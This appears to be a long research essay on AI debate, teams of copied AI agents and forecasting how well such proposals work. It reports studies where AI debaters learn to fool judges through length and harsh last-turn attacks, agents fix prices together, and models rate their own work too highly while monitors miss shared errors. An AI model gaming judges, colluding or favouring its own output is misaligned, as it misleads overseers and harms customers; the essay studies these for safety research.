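AI judges gained less from debate. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The researchers also had groups of seven AI judges discuss a debate after reading it. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer about twice as often as a wrong one (16.5% against 8.6%). When the judges were different models, those in the minority gave up a wrong answer more often than a correct one (27.8% against 11.1%).

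Rhetoric can also influence human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge AI debates about detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, length, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's opinion. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right.

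Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a typical attempt would probably have less effect. They also couldn't show that any one technique worked by itself. Two equally skilled debaters might cancel out each other's tricks, but the debate would then be a contest of rhetoric, and Irving and colleagues had hoped that honesty would give one side an advantage. Requiring true statements wouldn't solve the problem either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that a debater can steer the judge by framing truthful evidence selectively.

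*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) provides some evidence that lying puts AI debaters at a disadvantage. However, the questions were subjective, so the experiment couldn't measure whether judges reached the right answer. The advantage also comes from sincerity, so a model that sincerely believes something false would have it too.

### What happens when AI systems train on debates

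Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as a way to train AI systems, which could then answer questions without holding a debate. Training makes a judge's weaknesses more serious because it rewards any tactic that wins, including one that no human debater would think of.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems. The model played both Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. A weaker model judged whether Alice's answer was right without seeing the true answer. In a run without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge, and her rewards rose while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

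This result is encouraging, but it depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, Bob wrote increasingly long criticisms and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, although Kenton and colleagues noted that it also stopped Bob from explaining subtle errors in full.

A smaller project, *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking* (2026), produced a clear case of a lie beating the truth. Its critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, even correct ones. In the longer debates, the critic first agreed that a solution looked correct and then denounced it in the final turn, when the other side could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Even so, the solver became more accurate and did better than a model trained without a critic. These results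 come from a single training run for each set of rules. The rules also encouraged false attacks, because the critic always had to attack and had the last word, whereas Irving and colleagues let both debaters defend the same answer.

Other experiments suggest that debate helps only when the judge and the critic are capable enough. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate on code, logic and mathematics beat a single adviser only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was above that level when judging debates by Opus 4.6. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) adds that the critic must be better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. A critic who can't find the error has nothing useful to tell the judge, which is the difficulty Barnes had with her two pipes.

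Having evenly matched copies may matter less than Irving and colleagues expected. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), improving the debater who proposed answers but not the critic worked about as well as improving both. Adding rounds did make the judge harder to fool, and Kenton and colleagues also found that an extra round could make up for a weaker judge.

### Prover-estimator debate

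The main theoretical response to obfuscated arguments is *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025). It lets Bob, the honest debater, say how likely each claim is to be true, so he no longer has to find the false one.

Alice, the prover, splits her answer into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a human can judge. Alice earns points if she was right about the direction of Bob's errors, and loses points if she wasn't.

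Suppose Alice claims that a large number has no factors and splits the possible factors into ten ranges. Bob knows that one of her ten claims is false but has no idea which, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know either. If she picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average she gains

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

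In the original rules, her ignorance protected her, because Bob had to find the error. Here it prevents her from winning.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a dishonest Alice can gain at most a negligible amount on average against a suitable Bob, who needs computing power comparable to hers. They also proved that an honest Alice can always expect a positive score if she knows the answers to her own subclaims and her argument is stable.

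An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. A smaller ρ means that doubts about the subclaims produce less doubt about the conclusion. Suppose an argument concludes that most studies of a drug show that it works, because two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this, so ρ is 4. For a proof with 20 essential steps, ρ is 20, because a 1% doubt about each step can add up to a 20% doubt about the result.

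Arguments that combine many separate pieces of evidence therefore suit the method better than Hugh's long proof. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the debate gets deeper. An honest Alice is guaranteed an average score of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth. If ρ is 4 and the depth is five, that score is 1/4,096, which a training process might struggle to detect. The bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims but more than a billion for ten.

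The first version of the proof had an error in the definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected it, and the repaired version appeared in July 2026, about a year after the original.

The main objection to prover-estimator debate is that it leaves open the practical problem Barnes and Christiano wanted to solve, which is telling a long honest argument from an obfuscated one. If both arguments are unstable, the protocol can't tell them apart and rejects both. That is safer than accepting both, but a developer might learn nothing about the questions that matter most. Nobody has shown how many important questions have stable arguments, or whether a judge could recognise that the supporting pieces of evidence are independent.

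The first attempt to train models this way failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a small language model, with about a billion parameters, as prover and estimator on questions about long passages. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play instead of learning to argue honestly. Guan and Hou argued that the cause was a mismatch between the theory and the way models learn, and that the model's small size alone couldn't explain the failure. But a model that small might struggle to split a question sensibly under any rules, so the result is weak evidence about stronger models.

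The second Hugh has a real advantage when a lie comes down to something he can find and the judge can check, such as a pixel, a quotation or a single number. But knowing what the liar knows doesn't guarantee that he can find the error, because the liar may not know where it is either. Even if he finds it, he has to convince a judge who may prefer the longer speech.

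## Teams of AI agents that are copies of one model

A developer can start a thousand instances of one language model, which nobody can do with a person like Hugh. These instances are more alike than any pair of twins, so researchers can now measure some of what they could once only imagine.

### How a team of copies runs

A language model is a fixed set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to continue a text. To start a team, a developer runs the same weights many times and gives each instance, or agent, its own instructions and some tools, such as a file editor. Each agent builds up its own context, the text of its instructions plus whatever it has read, written and done so far. Two agents with the same context behave alike except for some randomness in how the model picks its words.

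Each agent starts with everything the model learned in training, but it knows nothing about what the other agents have done unless it can read their notes. An agent already knows graduate mathematics, whereas Yudkowsky's one-day workers had to spend the day learning algebra.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions, about 125 per agent, and cost $20,000. The finished compiler was 100,000 lines long and could build the core of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor. Each session began with a fresh context, so the project was also a relay like Ought's, but far more successful. The agents had a large collection of tests, so each newly started agent could quickly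 find out what still didn't work.

### Two very long proofs

The largest projects have been in mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, but nobody had written a complete proof in a form that a computer could check. Dozens of Claude agents did so in 11 days, using a programming language called Lean. They wrote 13 million lines of code and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems. The final proof uses 29,500 of those theorems.

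Their first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and other agents could look up which pieces were ready to work on. This is very close to how Hugh splits his conjecture into lemmas A, B and C. But agents on Prove2Me could also search for and reuse lemmas that other agents had already proved, which avoids the duplicated work Vaniver expected in HCH.

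Two months later, 1,000 agents produced the proof again without Prove2Me. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the team, which had one lead and 999 helpers. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes through an ordinary database, and the developers gave them no other guidance on how to organise themselves. The agents finished in 28.7 hours, wrote about a third as much text as the first team, and produced a proof one-seventh as long.

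The second team was about nine times as fast, but this doesn't show what the extra agents contributed, because the team also used a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence outline of the proof and 47 lemmas from the first proof. Someone imagining a hundred copies of Hugh would probably not have foreseen that they could overload a shared computer. In earlier trials with 100 agents on one machine, more than half the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

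Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports an even longer proof, of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and about 100 mathematicians had proved it in roughly 15,000 pages. Staff at Axiom, an AI company, directed dozens of agents that rewrote the proof in 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. They had to resolve 34 noteworthy differences from the published record, including a problem in the proof of one major theorem that required a different argument.

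Computer checking explains much of this success. In a large tree of human workers, one unnoticed mistake can ruin the result, but Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones. An agent that uses a lemma therefore doesn't need to trust the agent that proved it. Anthropic also used a program to confirm that the final statement was Fermat's Last Theorem, because a valid proof of the wrong statement would be useless. Lean doesn't check whether a lemma is worth proving, but only about 3% of the theorems in the first project went unused.

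People contributed most of the overall plan. Both projects followed published proofs, and Axiom's staff gave their agents an initial blueprint. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues credit 31 contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The researcher who ran the first Fermat project intervened less, giving occasional instructions such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". The mathematician Kevin Buzzard holds a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he thinks the result shows nothing about mathematics itself but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

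The agents still had to divide much of the work themselves, because a published proof leaves out thousands of steps that Lean requires. So copies can break up a very large problem when someone has supplied the main steps and a computer checks the detailed ones. This is strong evidence against the view that dividing hard thinking among copies is hopeless, but weaker evidence that copies would find the main steps for a problem nobody has solved.

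### One agent against several

These projects had no comparison group, so they don't show how a single agent with the same resources would have performed. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison with nine models and six sets of tasks, giving single agents and teams of up to four the same total computation.

They tried four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In another, a lead agent assigned the work and combined the results. In the other two, agents discussed the task as equals, one with a lead and one without. The table gives the share of tasks that a single agent completed, averaged across models, and how much better or worse the teams did relative to that.

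| Type of task | Single agent | Change with a team, worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line jobs | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

The average change was −0.3%, but some gains and losses were very large. Financial analysis is easy to divide, since one agent can read the news about a merger while another reads company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. Crafting an object in the game Minecraft is not easy to divide. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks in place and crafted the wall. A team split this into researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting, although only the crafting needed an agent. The team used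 much of its computation on messages.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is a rough guide, because their statistical model explained little more than a third of the variation in results it wasn't fitted to. It did predict the best kind of team 87% of the time. They tested each arrangement on only 20 software tasks and 20 command-line tasks, so small differences on those tasks mean little. The AI models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind the current ones.

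They report that separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a lead. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, rather than how often the teams failed at the final task. The teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

A fixed budget is also a harder test than HCH has to pass. Christiano needed only that ten copies together do slightly better than one, however much computation they used, and Wei Dai's argument assumed that labour was free. The Minecraft results still count against factored cognition, because they show that splitting a task can make the result worse. But a team that does worse than a single agent on the same total budget might do better if each copy had that budget to itself.

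Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares two ways of using many agents to find security flaws in 15 software projects. In the first, each agent searched its assigned part of the code alone. In the second, 45 agents shared a forum and could search anywhere. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the separate agents found 21 flaws and the group found 266.

However, the group produced about four times as much text, and roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the core parts of the code where the separate agents were told to look. Within those parts, the two methods found a similar number of flaws for the same amount of text. Only 12 flaws were found by both. Some agents in the group built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, much as Wentworth imagined his copies would if they could organise themselves.

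Coordination was much harder when agents depended on one another's work. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. In groups of 80, two older models each proposed around 900 changes to the shared code, but their changes often conflicted and few made it into the game. Agents running some newer models avoided conflicts by rarely editing each other's files. Only agents running the newest model, Claude Sonnet 5, shared files and got most of their changes accepted. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad. Working apart avoids conflicts, but an agent that sees only its own files can't suggest changes to another agent's, which is the drawback the engineer in the HCH discussion feared.

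*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when agents built web applications, the amount of text each agent processed was lowest in teams of about eight, then rose in larger teams as coordination took up more of the work. A larger team might still produce a better application, since the amount of text processed doesn't measure quality. The contrast with 1,000 agents proving Fermat's Last Theorem probably reflects the task, since a long proof has thousands of parts that a computer can check separately and a web application has far fewer.

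### Very small pieces

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applies an extreme form of factored cognition to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A fresh call to a language model chose each move.

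Several calls voted on every move until one candidate was three votes ahead. Suppose that each call is wrong with probability e, that errors are independent, and that there is only one wrong candidate. The wrong move then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − e)/e)³).

If e is 0.2%, a system without voting would make about 2,100 wrong moves. With voting, the chance of a wrong result on any one move is about 8 in a billion, so the whole run has about a 99% chance of having no errors. The actual run had none.

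A few moves needed many more votes than the others, which suggests that the calls tended to make the same mistake there. To reduce this, the system threw out answers that showed signs of confusion, such as being far too long, before counting votes. If most of the remaining calls had still given the same wrong move, that move would have won.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well because a simple rule gives the correct next move. The instructions included that rule, so nobody had to work out how to split the task. The calls resembled Yudkowsky's immortal dog operating a Turing machine, since together they solved a problem that none of them needed to understand. The experiment shows that errors needn't ruin a very long chain of work, which was one of the main worries about large trees, but it doesn't address the harder question of how to find good subtasks.

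In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Kraska and Khattab let the model choose how to divide a long text. They stored the text outside the model's context, and the model wrote short programs to search it, cut it up and send the pieces to further calls of a language model. This let the model work with texts up to about a hundred times longer than it could read at once. On one test that required comparing many pairs of entries, GPT-5 scored close to zero alone and 58% with this method.

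The arrangement looks like HCH, but the main experiments used only one level of calls below the top model, and GPT-5 sent its pieces to a smaller model, GPT-5 mini. The experiments show that delegation can overcome a limit on how much a model can read. They don't show whether adding more levels makes a system more capable, which Ought had also wanted to know.

### When every agent has the same idea

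Copies of Hugh who wake in identical rooms might all start painting the same wall, and AI agents that are copies of one model have behaved similarly. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked another group to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, even though they could talk to one another. They also ran into similar failures.

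Carlini's 16 agents had this problem when they tried to compile Linux. They all reached the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so 16 agents achieved little more than one. Carlini solved this by having an existing, reliable compiler compile a random selection of the files. Each agent then had different files to get working, so they could make progress in parallel. Giving the copies different starting points worked here because a test could show when an agent had succeeded.

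Similar behaviour can also overload a shared resource. Anthropic asked agents to run jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no way to coordinate except through that system. The agents wrote programs that requested a turn 30 times a second, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time. So copies of a model won't necessarily cooperate in that game, even though identical twins tended to.

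Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different contexts and some will run other companies' models. But mixing models may help less than hoped. In *Great Models Think Alike* (2025), Goel and colleagues measured how often models make the same mistakes, after adjusting for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. They found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable, and that a model acting as a judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it.

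In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues found similar uniformity on open-ended requests. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most of the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". No answer is wrong here, so the result doesn't measure error. But a team that needs an unusual idea may not get one by adding more models. And when models share a mistake, averaging their answers won't remove it.

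The Gradient Institute warns that agents can also reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them independently. A separate problem is that groups may fail to use what their members know. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four agents shared favoured the wrong option, but the private facts each agent held, taken together, favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running the model Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

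These agents had no conflicting interests, so the result partly answers Wei Dai's question about why shared goals might not be enough. An agent may not realise that a fact is important until it has heard the other agents' facts, and by then the group may have agreed on the wrong answer. Mythos 5 did much better, which suggests that more capable models can partly overcome this problem.

Copies may also be too generous when they review each other's work. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). The models tended to prefer their own output to better human work, and in research tasks they relied on their first attempts. In a tree where each copy judges answers from other copies, an answer could pass because it resembles what the reviewer would have written. Hugh might have the same weakness,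 and he would not discover it by picturing himself as a fair reviewer.

### From copies of a person to copies of a model

The agents in these teams are copies of one another, not of the researcher, so a researcher who asks "What would I do?" is describing a different mind from the agents'. Their model learned from the writing of a vast number of people, then from training that rewarded it for completing tasks well.

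Some predictions still carry over because they depend on how the work is organised. Anyone's notes leave things out, and identical workers tend to get stuck in the same place. Predictions based on one person's character are much less likely to carry over. Wentworth's mutinous copies and the loyal emulation in the uploading essay both resembled their originals in character, so a developer can't use either to predict what a thousand copies of Claude will do.

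Christiano's proposal was meant to narrow this gap by training a model to imitate a trusted person. Anyone who trusted that person could trust an exact imitation, but Yudkowsky argued that even small inaccuracies might make the model much less trustworthy.

Suppose a model answers as Hugh would except on one question in a million. Developers who compared the two on 10,000 random questions would have a 99% chance of seeing no difference. But a tree with a billion calls would contain about a thousand answers that Hugh wouldn't have given. If these are slips in algebra, other copies may catch them. The danger is that the model produces Hugh's usual answers by a different process, which gives very different answers to unusual questions. A low average error doesn't limit how bad the worst answers can be, and copies of the model would all give the same bad answer to the same question.

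Christiano replied that his approach requires that the agents not optimise for anything harmful, alone or together, but doesn't require perfect imitation. A model could imitate Hugh poorly, with worse algebra and different habits, and still meet that condition.

This is a good answer to the demand for exactness, but it means developers have to establish that a model is free of harmful aims, rather than establish likeness. They can measure likeness by comparing answers. Ruling out harmful aims is harder, because a model that has them might give the same answers as one without them until an opportunity arose. Imagining copies of oneself can't help with this, since the person imagining the copies takes their good intentions for granted.

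Developers have also moved further away from imitation. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that companies will train agents for teamwork instead of relying on elaborate instructions. If that training rewards agents for the team's results, they may learn to coordinate better than any group of Hughs could. But they would also have less reason to behave as a person would, and Christiano was trying to escape this trade-off between capability and safety.

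### Capable teams and safe teams

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is excellent evidence that a team of copies can do difficult work. It is very little evidence of whether the team could be trusted, because Lean accepts any valid proof, whatever its author intends. Martin writes that, as further precautions, the 1,000 agents had no internet access, a classifier checked every command and file change before it took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterward.

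All of these safeguards are external to the agents. In HCH, by contrast, the good judgement of the person at every point in the tree was supposed to make the final answer trustworthy. This difference matters most for questions where no program can check the answer, such as which transport system a city should build. A team could give biased advice on such questions even if it had proved thousands of theorems correctly.

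In one of Anthropic's more direct tests of behaviour, three to eight agents sold identical goods, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Each agent followed its instructions, and customers would have paid more as a result. Human sellers with the same instructions might well have done the same, so this doesn't show that the model had harmful aims. It does support Yudkowsky and Christiano's shared view that agents can each do their own job as intended and still cause harm together.

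Another experiment is relevant to Wentworth's fear that false but gripping messages would spread through a tree of honest copies. An agent had to make decisions, such as choosing a route, using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent about the lies, but it could detect them because the scouts' reports overlapped. When lies were frequent, Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Newer models generally did better, so how far a false message spreads may depend heavily on which model is copied.

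The lying scout followed a script, though, and its lies contradicted what honest scouts reported. A mistake that comes from the model itself would be harder to catch, because every copy might make it, leaving no report to contradict it. The findings of Goel and colleagues suggest that a model monitoring a team of similar models may also overlook some of the errors it shares with them and rate their work too highly.

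## How much weight an imagined verdict deserves and how to test it

Developers can now watch a thousand AI agents prove a theorem, but nobody can yet run HCH on the questions it was meant for, such as which transport system a city should build. Researchers will therefore keep imagining copies of themselves, and they need a way to decide how much an imagined success should change their minds.

### What a good picture is worth

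One way is to treat the picture as a piece of evidence and ask for its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the claim is that a proposal is sound, meaning that it would work as intended:

likelihood ratio = P(picture looks good | sound) ÷ P(picture looks good | unsound).

Suppose that a fifth of proposals of this kind are sound, and that a researcher's imagined verdict is favorable for 80% of the sound ones and 60% of the unsound ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, 200 are sound, and 160 of those get a favorable verdict. Of the 800 unsound proposals, 480 also get one. A favorable verdict is therefore about 1.33 times as likely for a sound proposal as for an unsound one (80/60). Since 160 of the 640 proposals with favorable verdicts are sound, such a verdict should raise the researcher's confidence from 20% to 25%.

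These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but the result depends on how often unsound proposals look good. A researcher who approved every sound proposal and 95% of the unsound ones would have a ratio of 1.05, and their approval would raise the probability that a proposal is sound from 20% to only 21%. Wentworth distrusted his own simulation for this reason, since he expected nearly everybody to think well of a society of themselves.

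Asking colleagues to imagine the proposal too would help if their verdicts were independent. Five favorable verdicts, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.33, would together raise a 20% probability to 51%. But if all five people have read the same description and pictured the same two Hughs handing over a lemma, their verdicts provide little more evidence than one would.

### When an imagined failure counts for more

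In the same example, the picture looks bad for 40 of the 200 sound proposals and 320 of the 800 unsound ones. Only 40 of those 360 are sound, so a bad picture lowers the probability that a proposal is sound from 20% to 11%. That halves the odds, whereas a good picture raises them by only a third. A bad picture shifts the odds more because most pictures look good, so when someone approves of nearly everything they imagine, their disapproval is stronger evidence than their approval.

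An imagined failure can also be easier to check than an imagined success. A proposal succeeds only if every step works, including steps nobody thought to picture, but one broken step can make it fail. Once someone describes that step, others can examine it without imagining anything. For example, anyone could compare cousin_it's brainwashing message with the definition of HCH, and Christiano accepted that the definition allowed bad solutions. A participant in the 2022 discussion of HCH made a similar point about factored cognition. Examples of problems people split successfully are easy to find, but a plan that relies on splitting every part of a problem fails if one essential part can't be split.

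This advantage is limited because the failure often applies only to one version of a proposal. Someone who rejected all teams of copies because of Vaniver's duplicated lemmas would have been wrong, since the agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem could search one another's work.

A determined critic can also imagine a disaster for almost any proposal. If a critic finds a worrying scenario for 99% of unsound proposals and 95% of sound ones, finding one for a new proposal should lower the probability that it is sound from 20% to only about 19%. "I can't see how this would work" doesn't count as a concrete failure, because it doesn't identify a step that others can examine.

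### How well experts predict research results

An experienced researcher may find a ratio of 1.33 insulting. Several studies have compared experts' predictions of research results with the actual results.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 researchers in natural language processing to read descriptions of two competing ideas and predict which had done better on a set of standard tests. Five researchers judged each of 45 pairs, working in their own areas and taking about nine minutes per judgement. The majority was right on 48.9% of the pairs, slightly worse than chance. Using only the most accurate researcher for each topic raised this to 60%, but Wen and colleagues could identify those researchers only because they already knew the answers.

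With 45 pairs, the majority's true accuracy could be as high as about 64%. But the researchers didn't agree with one another much either. On average, each agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, compared with 69% for five people tossing coins, because everyone's own vote counts towards the majority. They were also often misled by mathematically complex ideas that turned out not to work.

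These figures are easy to turn into likelihood ratios. If both ideas are equally likely to win beforehand, a forecaster who picks the winner with probability p supplies a ratio of

p ÷ (1 − p).

An accuracy of 60% gives a ratio of 1.5, and the invented ratio of 1.33 corresponds to an accuracy of 57%. So 1.33 isn't obviously too low for an expert, especially since picturing an organisation of ten thousand copies is probably harder than comparing two ideas in one's own field.

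A language model did better after training on past results. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons and let it look up older papers. It was right on 64.4% of the pairs that the experts judged and on 77% of a much larger set, where it had scored close to chance before the training. When they trained it on its own written reasons for the correct answers, instead of on the outcomes alone, it scored 48%.

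Reasons may still be useful. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a small model to explain its choices, and it reached 71% accuracy. A version that gave no reasons reached 77%, and GPT-5, without this training, reached 61%. In both studies the large gains came from learning how thousands of earlier ideas had turned out, and nobody has a record like that for groups of human copies.

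Social scientists did better at predicting how hard people would work. DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, paid online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes, in 18 treatments with different motivations, such as bonuses or comparisons with other workers. They told 208 academics the results of three treatments and asked them to forecast the other 15. The academics' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual academics.

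A researcher who consults only their own imagination is like one of those individuals. Expertise might not help, because professors with more citations or more experience of the topic were no more accurate. Students and online workers misjudged the general level of effort by more than the academics did, but they ranked the treatments just as well. Similarly, the thesis writers could tell who would finish later but not when.

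DellaVigna and Pope did find one good guide to people's accuracy in forecasting a treatment, which was how well they had forecast other treatments. Researchers could test themselves the same way. Suppose they imagine 40 ways of dividing up a puzzle, record which ones look good, and then try them all on volunteers. If 15 work, and they had picked 12 of those 15 and 15 of the 25 that failed, their rates would be the 80% and 60% of the earlier example. Forty trials would give only rough figures, which might not carry over to much larger groups, but that would be better than assuming their imagination is reliable.

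For alignment research itself, the available evidence measures how often researchers agree. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a language model. Before any discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal only about 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussing the proposals with a partner. These preferences were compared with those of researchers who had held a separate discussion, so the agreement wasn't simply the result of partners persuading each other. But nobody had carried out the proposals, so the researchers may have agreed on the wrong ones.

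Researchers usually get to run an experiment, look at the result and choose the next one, so they don't have to know in advance what will work. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had 24 experts work this way on eight problems in AI research, with a fixed coding agent running the experiments they designed. The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation.

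Jaffe and Sherburn also gave the same problems to AI models, and then tested how well models could forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments, most designed by models and the rest by the experts. The forecasting models could see the scores of earlier experiments in the same series, which is far more information than anyone has when imagining copies. Predicting that each score would match the previous one gave an error of 0.61, and random variation alone accounted for at least 0.21. The models closed about half the gap between these two figures. This tested models and not the experts, but it shows that forecasting the next experiment is hard even when the earlier results are available.

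### Starting from similar projects

The 20% in the worked example also needs a basis. Reference-class forecasting, which grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, bases such a starting figure on the record of similar projects instead of on the plan for the new one.

*Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) explains the method with a city that wants to build a subway. The planners first collect comparable rail projects that other people have finished. They work out how far each project's final cost exceeded its estimate, and use the spread of overruns to adjust their own estimate. According to figures cited by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues in *Reference class forecasting*, planners of a rail project have to add 40% to their estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 68% to reduce the chance of an overrun to 10%. A subway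 estimated at $1 billion would therefore need a budget of $1.4 billion or $1.68 billion, depending on which of these risks the planners accept.

Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compared 39 transport projects approved after that date with 50 large projects from an earlier government study. The average overrun was 38% in the earlier projects and 5% in the later ones. Of the later projects, 62% stayed within budget, against a target of 50%. In the United States, which used another method, 53% of similar projects stayed within budget, against a target of 70%.

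The comparison is imperfect because the earlier study covered other kinds of project as well as transport, and Park left out cancelled projects and those still under construction. As in the tutorial experiment by Buehler and colleagues, reducing the average bias also didn't make individual forecasts reliable. The later British projects ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, with a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points.

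Other studies disagree about how much reference class forecasting helps. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, found that it forecast both cost and time on real projects better than the usual methods. Themsen, in *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, concluded the opposite about cost from a long case study of a Danish public project. Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles and judged the results mixed but positive overall. They stressed that the method depends on finding past projects that are similar enough.

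### What a group of copies resembles

Finding similar projects is especially hard for a group of copies, because nobody has ever run one made of people. The obvious candidates all match it in some ways and not in others:

| Reference class | What it shares with a group of copies | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Many people dividing up a large job | Staff have different interests, skills and memories |
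| Juries | Several people judging one question on the same evidence | Jurors differ from one another and don't divide up the work |
| Research teams | A common aim and an unsolved problem | Members keep their memories for years |
| Computer programs | Identical parts that communicate only by messages | Somebody has already specified what each part must do |
| Teams of AI agents | Real copies that start without shared context | They are copies of a model and not of a person |

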